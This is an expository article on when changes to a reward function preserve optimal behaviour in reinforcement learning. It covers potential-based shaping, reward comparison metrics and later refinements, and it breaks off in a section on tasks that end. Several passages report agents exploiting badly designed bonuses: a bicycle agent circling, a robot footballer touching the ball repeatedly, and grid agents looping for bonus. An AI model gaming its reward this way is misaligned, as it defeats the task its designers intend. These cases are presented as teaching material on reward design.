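# Which Changes to a Reward Preserve Optimal Behaviour, and How Reward Models Are Compared

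## Rewards, policies and three ways two rewards can agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward for each step the agent takes is a number set by a rule called the reward function. In a board game the rule is easy to write, since it can give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. For most tasks outside games, nobody knows how to write the rule in full, so engineers fit a reward function to data about what people want. They then have to find out whether the fitted function matches the intended one, and comparing the two number by number does not work.

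Multiplying a reward function R by 1000 makes every course of action earn 1000 times as much, so the best one is still the best, even though every nonzero value changes. In contrast, εR and −εR can be made as close together as desired by choosing a small enough positive number ε, yet whatever is best under one is worst under the other (unless R makes no difference between courses of action). In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use these two pairs to reject the simplest measure of difference, the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between two functions' values. Rewards should instead be compared by their effect on behaviour, which takes some vocabulary to state exactly.

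### The decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The reward function R(s, a, s') gives the reward for the step from state s by action a to state s'. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

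A policy π is a rule that says with what probability the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy produces a path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that path is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return J(π) is the average of G over the paths that π produces. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. An optimal policy takes, in every state, only actions with the highest achievable Q. Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy chosen with some other reward. If the best policy has an expected true return of 10 and the chosen one has 7, the regret is 3.

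In a world with two rooms, 0 and 1, an agent starts in room 0 and has two actions, *stay* and *move*, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9, and R gives 1 for each step that ends in room 1. Going to room 1 and staying there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Alternating between the rooms earns a reward on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Never moving earns 0. Under the best policy, V is 10 in both rooms. In room 0, *move* has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and *stay* has 0.9 × 10 = 9, because waiting one step delays all later rewards. An agent trained on −εR never leaves room 0, so its regret under R is 10, however small ε is.

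One more object makes the comparison of rewards much easier. The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for every possible step, how often the policy takes that step, with later visits discounted by γ in the same way as rewards. In the two-room world it looks like this:

| Policy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | J under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 and stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Alternate | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
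| Move with probability 1/16 at each step, then stay | 6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Never move | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of visits adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The expected return is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward for that step. This is the inner product J(π) = η · R, where η is the occupancy measure. The policy and the dynamics affect the expected return only through η, and the expected return is linear in R.

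Expected return is not linear in the policy itself, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at every step in room 0 to decide between *stay* and *move*, and stays once it reaches room 1. This policy is halfway between never moving, which has an expected return of 0, and moving at once, which has an expected return of 10. Its own expected return is 9.09, because the agent soon reaches room 1. Averaging the occupancy measures of never moving and moving at once gives an expected return of exactly 5. A policy that moves with probability 1/11 at each step in room 0, then stays in room 1, has that averaged occupancy measure.

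### Three levels of agreement

Two rewards agree in the weakest useful sense when they have the same best policies. Suppose R also subtracted 2 points for each step from room 1 back to room 0. Going to room 1 and staying would still be worth 10 and still be best, but alternating would now be worth 5.26 − 2 × 4.74 = −4.21, less than never moving. An agent that learns perfectly behaves identically under both rewards, but one that learns imperfectly may not, because the two rewards rank mistakes differently.

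A stricter requirement is that the rewards rank all policies, including those that act at random, in the same order by expected return. If the charge for leaving room 1 is lowered to half a point, alternating is worth 2.89, and the three deterministic policies keep their order, with values of 10, 2.89 and 0. But the dawdling policy in the table, which moves with probability 1/16, never leaves room 1 once there, so it is still worth 4. It used to rank below alternating and now ranks above it.

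The strictest demand concerns the returns themselves: they should be equal up to a positive scale and a constant, so that one is a times the other plus b, with a greater than 0. For expected returns this adds nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards which order all policies alike must already satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b. The reason is the linearity of J in the occupancy measure. If the orders agree, some increasing function f turns J₂ into J₁. Take two policies worth s and t under the second reward, and a policy whose occupancy measure mixes theirs in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. Both rewards must value the mixture at the same mix of the two original values, so

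f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t).

An increasing function with this property is a straight line. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the same short proof for the case where a policy only chooses an answer to a prompt. The straight-line result also explains why the half-point charge had to cause a reversal somewhere. The charge moved 5.26 but left 10 and 0 unchanged, and a straight line that leaves those two values unchanged would have left 5.26 unchanged too.

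The requirement becomes stricter when it covers the return G of every path, including paths that cannot occur under the present dynamics. In the two-room world, *stay* in room 0 never ends in room 1. A reward function still assigns a number to that transition, and changing the number from 1 to −100 alters no policy's expected return. If the floor later becomes slippery, so that the agent sometimes slides through the door, the two rewards give different expected returns to policies that choose *stay* in room 0. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards whose path returns agree up to scale and a constant order policies the same way under any dynamics.

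Geometry gives an idea of how much two rewards can differ and still agree. A reward function for the two rooms is a list of eight numbers, one for each combination of room, action and next room. The occupancy measures vary in only two independent directions. (Skalse and Abate find that, in general, the number of directions is the number of states times one less than the number of actions.) Changes to the reward in the other six dimensions can shift every policy's return by the same amount but cannot change the order of the policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that two rewards order policies the same way exactly when the angle between them is zero after projection onto the directions in which occupancy measures vary.

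*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how the levels differ in practice. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. Its user ranks A over B over C, while the learned reward ranks A over C over B. In training the agent goes to A, the user's first choice, so its regret is zero. Then A becomes unreachable, and the same agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing only the best policies under the two rewards would not reveal this problem, but comparing how they order all policies would, even while A was reachable, because the two rewards rank a policy that goes to B and one that goes to C in opposite orders.

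### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Engineers train reward models, which are learned reward functions, mostly on demonstrations or comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains an expert's demonstrated behaviour. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem ill-posed because several distinct rewards can explain the same behaviour. For comparisons, people say which of two paths, or two answers from a language model, they prefer. Engineers usually assume that these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the two paths have total rewards x and y, a person picks the first with probability eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), so a path with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to x and y doesn't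 change this probability, so comparisons don't fully determine the reward either.

The obvious way to check the result is to train a policy on the reward model and watch what the policy does, but this takes a lot of computation. For most of the policies in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a single run took 32 high-end graphics processors about 48 hours, or some 1,500 processor-hours. According to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the computation required leads teams to test most changes to a language model's reward model on short runs or not at all. Short runs can also mislead. When the same study ranked a set of deliberately altered reward models by how far the trained policy's score outran its quality, the ranking over the first 30 training steps had reversed by step 200, though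 real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

A full training run can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when the learned reward is right but is judged wrong because training fails to find a good policy for it. Yu and colleagues note that the result of a run also depends on the learning algorithm and on chance in the environment. With language models, it also depends on how the reward model and the policy are paired. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that performance can drop significantly when the two derive from different model families, so the reward model with the top benchmark score may not train the best policy. A disappointing policy is therefore weak evidence against its reward model, although this finding is not quite proof of a false negative, since a high benchmark score does not establish that a reward is right.

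False positives, like the agent that goes to A for the wrong reasons, are the more worrying error. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for them by freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how much the original policy trained while the reward model was learning. More training made the original policy better and the new policies worse. They tentatively suggest that when the original policy is well trained, the reward model mostly sees comparisons between good stretches of running, and so learns little about the clumsy movements of a policy that has just started training.

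They also used a small grid world in which a wall with a narrow doorway separated the inside from the outside, and the true reward was for staying inside. The original policy rarely went out, so the data did not keep the learned reward low outside, and it was sometimes spuriously high there. Some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures but hardly changed the original policy, so observing that policy could not have shown which reward was sound. The tasks were simple and the comparisons synthetic, and McKinney and colleagues leave open whether averaging also works at larger scale.

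Checking the reward model's outputs on held-out data avoids the training run but has the same weakness. Skalse and colleagues argue that such a test covers only the data it draws on, and that optimising the reward moves the agent away from that data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes cases where the check would mislead in either direction. One learned reward closely matched the true reward in its training environment but was computing something different, and its outputs were well off elsewhere. In another case, an unfamiliar object distorted the outputs, but the reward still produced a good policy.

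The alternative is to measure a distance between the two reward functions directly, as EPIC does (Gleave and colleagues, 2020). A suitable distance is a pseudometric. Like an ordinary distance, it is never negative, is zero from any object to itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from R₁ to R₃ by way of R₂ is never shorter than going straight. Unlike an ordinary distance, it may also be zero between two different objects, so R and 1000R can lie at distance zero. A crude pseudometric is 0 if two rewards order all policies alike and 1 otherwise, but it is of little use because it puts a near miss as far from R as −R. Building a finer one requires knowing which rewards belong at distance zero. Positive multiples of a reward do, and so do the rewards produced from it by potential shaping, a much larger family of changes that add bonuses and have been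 known since 1999.

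## 1999: the bonuses that never change the best policy

Before 1999, the best-known changes to a scale of value that leave choices unaffected came from utility theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Each outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. If outcomes A, B and C have utilities 10, 6 and 0, then B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, which has an expected utility of 5. Tripling every utility and adding 7 makes B worth 25 and the lottery 22, so B is still better. Squaring the utilities keeps A above B above C, but makes B worth 36 and the lottery 50, so the lottery is now better. The only changes that preserve preferences over all lotteries are multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant.

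In a Markov decision process, a whole path can be treated as the outcome, with its return as the utility. The same rule then applies to returns, but the rewards for single steps can vary more, because many different sets of step rewards add up to the same returns. Operations researchers were using something like this freedom in the 1970s. Porteus (1975), in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a result similar to the 1999 theorem, along with transformations of the dynamics that preserve the optimal policy. Porteus wanted to speed up calculation in processes that were already fully specified, while the 1999 theorem arose from a problem with agents that have to learn by trial and error.

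### Bonuses that backfire

An agent that gets a reward only when it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it gets any. Animal trainers solve the same problem by shaping, which means rewarding progress towards the behaviour they want. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an animal that must learn to press a lever for food. Feeding it when it approaches the lever works faster than waiting for it to press the lever by accident. In reinforcement learning, the engineer adds a bonus F(s, a, s') to the reward R. The agent trains on R + F, but the engineer still judges it by R.

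A badly chosen bonus can lead an agent to collect the bonus instead of completing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

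Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent collects more reward the longer it puts off reaching the goal.

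Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer with the same fault. It gets a bonus for reaching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score. An engineer could try to make the bonus small enough that goals still matter more, but Parr considers that balance hard to strike.

Klassen fixes the four-position example by subtracting 3 from the reward for every step back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus. Whatever path the agent takes, its total bonus depends only on where it starts and ends.

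### The theorem and why it works

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the bonus to

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential can be any function of the state, but it must be bounded if there are infinitely many states. Adding F to R is called potential shaping. The theorem shows that every bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics and R. It also shows that no other additive bonus guarantees this without further assumptions about the decision process.

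The first half follows from adding up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first three, discounted like any other reward, are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀),
γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁),
γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Each step's positive term cancels the negative term of the next step. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it, which leaves −Φ(s₀). So the bonuses change the return of every endless path by −Φ(s₀), and the agent has no say in where it starts. (Tasks that end need a condition on the potential of their final states.)

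Since every path from s loses Φ(s), so does every average over such paths. For any policy π, optimal or not, the shaped values are

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term does not depend on the action a, so all the action values in a given state fall by the same amount. The best action stays the best, and the gaps between actions don't change. Averaged over the starting states, every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant, so the order of policies doesn't change either. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen and *Reward Shaping* both point out. For example, a policy with a regret of 3 under R also has a regret of 3 under R + F.

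Klassen proves the result for optimal policies by a different route, which shows why the discount factor has to be in the formula. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its expected reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets. The result is

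Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal action values of the shaped problem.

In the two-room world with γ = 0.9, where R pays 1 for each step that ends in room 1, let Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 10. The rewards change as follows:

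| Step | R | Bonus F | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move to room 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Move to room 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

From room 0, three policies have the same values as before, even though the new reward looks like a different task. It gives 10 for entering room 1, −10 for leaving it and 0 for staying in either room. Going to room 1 and staying there earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards, for a total of 10. Alternating between the rooms is worth 10 − 9 + 8.1 − … = 10/1.9, or about 5.26, and never moving is worth 0. From room 1, every policy's value falls by 10. The best policy's value drops from 10 to 0, and the value of leaving for one step and coming back drops from 9 to −1.

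Suppose the engineer had given the agent the bonus of 10 for entering room 1 and no penalty for leaving, as with the bicycle. Going to room 1 and staying would be worth 20, but repeatedly entering and leaving would be worth 11/(1 − 0.81), or 57.9, so the best policy would be to go in and out of room 1 forever.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single steps in a loop can carry positive bonuses, but telescoping prevents a policy from raising its total by looping. In the two-room example, going from room 1 to room 0 and back brings bonuses of −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. Staying in room 1 for the same two steps brings −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The loop's total bonus is not zero, but it is the same as the total for staying put.

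Adding the constant b from utility theory to the reward for every step is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ(s) = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. Multiplying the reward by a positive scale is a separate change. Combining scaling and shaping gives the family aR(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the scale a is greater than 0. Every reward in this family orders policies exactly as R does under any dynamics.

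### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

To prove the converse, Ng and colleagues assumed that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves it from a weaker assumption and also shows where the potential comes from.

Suppose a bonus F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the reward and the dynamics. If the reward R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under R, so every policy must also be optimal under R + F, which equals F. An agent whose only reward is F must therefore be indifferent between all policies.

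F therefore can't depend on the action. If two actions both led from s to s' for certain and F were larger for one of them, a policy that chose the other would not be optimal under F.

If two endless paths start in the same state, we can choose dynamics that let the agent follow either one. Under F, all actions in a state are equally good, so the value of the starting state equals the first bonus on either path plus γ times the value of the next state. Applying the same equation to each later state on a path shows that the value of the starting state equals the discounted total of F along that path. This holds for both paths, so their totals are equal.

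Every state s thus has a single number attached to it, the total bonus on any path from s. Let Φ(s) be minus that number. A path that begins with the step from s to s' has a total of F(s, s') plus γ times the total from s', which gives

−Φ(s) = F(s, s') − γΦ(s').

Rearranged, this is F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so the bonus is potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues compare it to a conservative force field, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

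Under a zero reward, every policy is already optimal, so training on F could not lead the agent to a bad one, but with a small nonzero reward it could. If F favours one policy over another by some amount, we can choose an R that favours the second by half that amount. The second policy is then better under R, but the first is better under R + F.

According to Parr, people sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the bonus. This mistake can change the best policy. In the two rooms with the same potential as before, the bonus is 10 for entering room 1, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either room. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for each step that ends in room 0. Staying in room 0 is then the best policy, worth 5, while going to room 1 and staying there is worth 0. With the bonus added, going to room 1 and staying there is worth 10 and staying in room 0 is still worth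 5, so an agent that learns perfectly will go to room 1 and get no true reward.

With the original R, which rewards steps that end in room 1, the same faulty bonus does not change the best policy. The three policies are worth 20, 10.53 and 0 from room 0, exactly double their old values. Leaving out the discount adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to a proper potential bonus. Here that is an extra 0.1 × 10 = 1 for each step that ends in room 1, which is the same as R. Whether this mistake changes the best policy therefore depends on the true reward.

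The second half of the theorem establishes that any bonus that is not potential-based changes the best policy under some combination of dynamics and reward. Such a bonus may still be harmless in the particular environment where someone wants to use it. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes misread this converse as proof that every useful bonus has to be potential-based. Work from 2022 catalogued the changes that are safe in one fixed environment. In the two-room world, potentials account for two of the six dimensions of harmless change, one for each room. The other four are the rewards for impossible transitions, which are harmless only under the present dynamics.

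Designers usually know something about the dynamics. In a grid world, where an agent moves between neighbouring squares, a designer may be unsure where the walls are but can be certain that the agent will not jump across the map. This knowledge rules out most conceivable dynamics, but Jenner and colleagues prove that it often makes no other kinds of bonus safe. They describe partial knowledge as a list of transitions that might be possible. Potential shaping remains the only safe additive bonus provided that, wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions leading to each. The assumption fails if, for example, the designer knows that some state has only one available action and that chance decides what follows.

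They also give a test for a bonus that is given only as a list of numbers, without a formula. The test compares pairs of two-step paths that share their first and last states. Under potential shaping, both paths in each pair must have the same total discounted bonus. In the two rooms, the proper bonus gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for waiting one step in room 0 and then moving, and 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 for moving at once and then waiting. The version without the discount gives 9 and 10, so it fails. Passing the test for every such pair proves that the bonus comes from a potential, as long as any two steps out of the same state can each be followed by a step into a common third state.

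Jenner and colleagues show that an additive bonus which preserves the best policies for every R also preserves the order of all policies, because it gives every policy the same return. The first two levels of agreement between rewards are therefore equivalent for bonuses that must work for every R. Someone comparing two rewards without knowing where an agent will use them can safely ignore a difference of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but no other fixed difference.

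### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, good or bad, so it gives no hint about which one helps an agent learn. The Bellman argument does. If Φ is the optimal value function V* of the original problem, the optimal values of the shaped problem are V* − V* = 0 in every state. The expected shaped reward of an action is then

E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward for a bad action already includes everything that the action will cost later.

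In the two rooms, V* is 10 everywhere, so the ideal bonus is −1 for every step. The shaped rewards are −1 for staying in room 0, 0 for moving to room 1, 0 for staying there and −1 for leaving. An agent that chose each action by its immediate reward alone would behave optimally. Value iteration is a standard method that starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly recalculates each value from those of the states that can follow. With the original R, it takes 44 rounds to get within 0.1 of the correct value of 10. With the ideal potential, the starting values are already correct. With the potential of 0 and 10 from the table, which is not ideal, it takes one round.

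Anyone who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so the practical advice is to guess it. Ng and colleagues tested such guesses in a grid-world experiment, whose design Klassen describes. The agent starts in one corner of a square grid and must reach the opposite corner. It can try to move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of -1 and future rewards are not discounted, so the value of a square is minus the expected number of steps from there to the goal.

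A move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, since the random moves roughly cancel out. This suggests the potential

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in steps)/0.8,

with the distance counted along the grid lines. In a grid of 10 by 10 squares, for instance, the starting corner is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Ng and colleagues compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping. The halved potential is wrong about the value of nearly every square, so it checks whether a poor guess is still of use.

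Without shaping, every step earns −1, so the reward for a single step doesn't indicate which direction is better. With Φ₀, a step that brings the agent one square closer to the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step away earns −2.25. If the random moves are equally likely to go in each of the four directions, then away from the edges an attempt to move towards the goal has an expected shaped reward of 0, as it would with the ideal potential, and an attempt to move away has −2. With the halved potential, these become −0.5 and −1.5. The gap is half as wide, but attempts to move towards the goal still have the higher expected reward from the first step.

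The second experiment added numbered flags to the grid. The agent had to collect flags 1 to 4 in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded which ones it already had. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the right route may lead away from it. So the potential counted completed stages instead:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway through its current stage. Collecting the first flag raises the potential from −0.9t to −0.7t, which brings a bonus of a fifth of t, and moving around between flags brings none. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate of the value function.

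The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials like these, based on distances or subgoals, can substantially reduce learning time. Both tasks were small, though, and their designers knew enough about the solutions to make a decent estimate of V*. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, Parr suggests a similar potential equal to minus the angle by which the pole leans. With this potential, the agent learns almost at once that leaning is bad, rather than after the many falls it would need if the only reward were a penalty for falling over.

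Parr points out that a bad potential may slow learning down and waste the agent's exploration on the wrong states, although the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. The proof established which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged, but not which of them speed up learning. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, observed that Ng and colleagues, like others who worked on shaping, had shown faster learning only by experiment.

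## 2003 to 2026: where the shaping guarantee holds and where it fails

The 1999 theorem compares best policies and leaves out how an agent learns them. Wiewiora worked out what potential shaping does to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward for the step, and the expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update.

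Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that go through exactly the same steps. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The other receives no bonus but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Let Δ be the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that the changes in the two tables have been equal so far. The error of the learner with the bonus is then

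r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a).

The other learner's error is the same sum, but its γΦ(s') comes from the table entries for the next state and its −Φ(s) from the entry being updated. Both learners therefore make the same change at each step. Since both start with no changes, their total changes stay equal throughout training.

In the two-room world with potentials of 0 and 10, suppose both learners begin by moving to room 1, with α = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0. The first learner gets a shaped reward of 10 and its entries for room 1 are 0, so its error is 10. The second learner gets a reward of 1, but its entries for room 1 are 10, so its error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Both raise their estimate for *move* from 0 to 5.

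The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the difference doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing the gaps between action values, as nearly all agents do. A Q-learner therefore gains nothing from a fixed potential that it couldn't get from better initial values. If the states are few enough to list, Wiewiora recommends setting the table's initial values instead of adding the bonus.

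The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning. When an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high keep it polynomial if actions have deterministic outcomes, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent moves on to untried ones. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks, which don't store a separate value for each state.

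### Potentials over actions

An adviser may know which action is good without knowing what any state is worth. A potential can express this advice if it depends on the action as well as the state. The bonus is then γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the agent's next action. The sum along a path still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of first action, a₀.

In room 0, *move* is worth 10 and *stay* is worth 9. Suppose an adviser recommends moving by setting Φ(0, *move*) to 3 and all other potentials to 0. The shaped values are 7 for *move* and 9 for *stay*, so an agent that takes the action with the higher shaped value stays. To preserve the best policy, the agent has to take the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the values of 10 and 9. With this rule, the agent also follows the adviser's recommendation at the start. Before learning,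 every Q′ is 0, so the agent rates *move* at 3 and *stay* at 0 and tries moving first.

The guarantee now depends on how the agent chooses actions as well as on its reward, so an ordinary agent trained on the shaped reward alone would not have it. The bonus also depends on the agent's next action, so it is not a reward function of the form R(s, a, s').

### Potentials that change during training

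Designers often want to revise a potential as training goes on, for example by learning it from the agent's experience. Some researchers believed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it can, provided the bonus is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. The potential that counts in the agent's favour when it enters a state is then the same number that counts against it when it leaves, even if the designer has revised the potential in between. All the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀, t₀). Their demonstrations used random potentials that never settled.

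Shaping with a potential that changes during training is no longer equivalent to choosing the agent's starting values, because values set before training cannot include later changes to the potential. Devlin and Kudenko see this as an advantage because it lets a designer keep influencing where the agent explores.

Many agents store past steps and train on them again, which makes it easy to mix up versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma describes two ways of updating the stored bonuses. If a program recomputes Φ(s') with the newest potential but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. If it recomputes both, the bonus is ordinary potential shaping under the current potential. But the agent's reward changes whenever the potential is revised, and the theorem does not cover how well an agent learns from a changing reward.

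### Turning any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, combined action-dependent and changing potentials in a more ambitious scheme. An expert writes any bonus E(s, a), such as 1 point for every step right or down in a grid, and the agent converts it into a potential. The conversion uses the Bellman equation. If Φ is the action-value function for the reward −E, then on average

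Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a), so the bonus built from Φ equals the expert's bonus on average. While learning the task, the agent also learns Φ in a second table and uses its current estimates as a changing potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the bonuses shift each action value by −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the starting table. If Φ₀ were all zeros, the agent would not need to correct its choices.

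They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner. When they added the expert's bonus directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that kept giving it the bonus, and its performance got worse over time. With the converted bonus, it learned much faster than an agent without advice. The method also beat the alternatives they tried at balancing a pole on a cart.

The claim that this preserves the best policy seems to conflict with the converse of the 1999 theorem. Once Φ has converged, the agent receives an average extra reward of E, so it is effectively training on R + E, and an arbitrary E can change which policy is best.

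Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, located the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The bonuses from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the table at that time. The 2015 formula uses Φ₀, so it is correct only for the first step of training. After that, Φₜ is generally not zero, so the agent has to add Φₜ back whenever it chooses an action.

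To demonstrate the flaw, Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid and an expert who rewarded steps away from the goal. The 2015 method failed to reach the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected version reached it. When the expert gave good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. They attribute this to Φ being learned from −E, which makes its value for a recommended action keep falling. The correction adds the latest and lowest value, while the agent's estimates still reflect bonuses computed from earlier, higher ones, and the difference counts against the recommended action.

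They then proposed a method that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the true reward and Φ from −E, and takes the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. With good advice, this agent learned faster than an unadvised one on both the large grid and the pole. With bad advice on the small grid, it still found the best policy. However, they tuned the number of episodes to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best setting they found was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who can't tell good advice from bad would still eventually get the best policy, but learning might take longer.

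### Tasks that end

On an infinite trajectory, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing which state it ends in.

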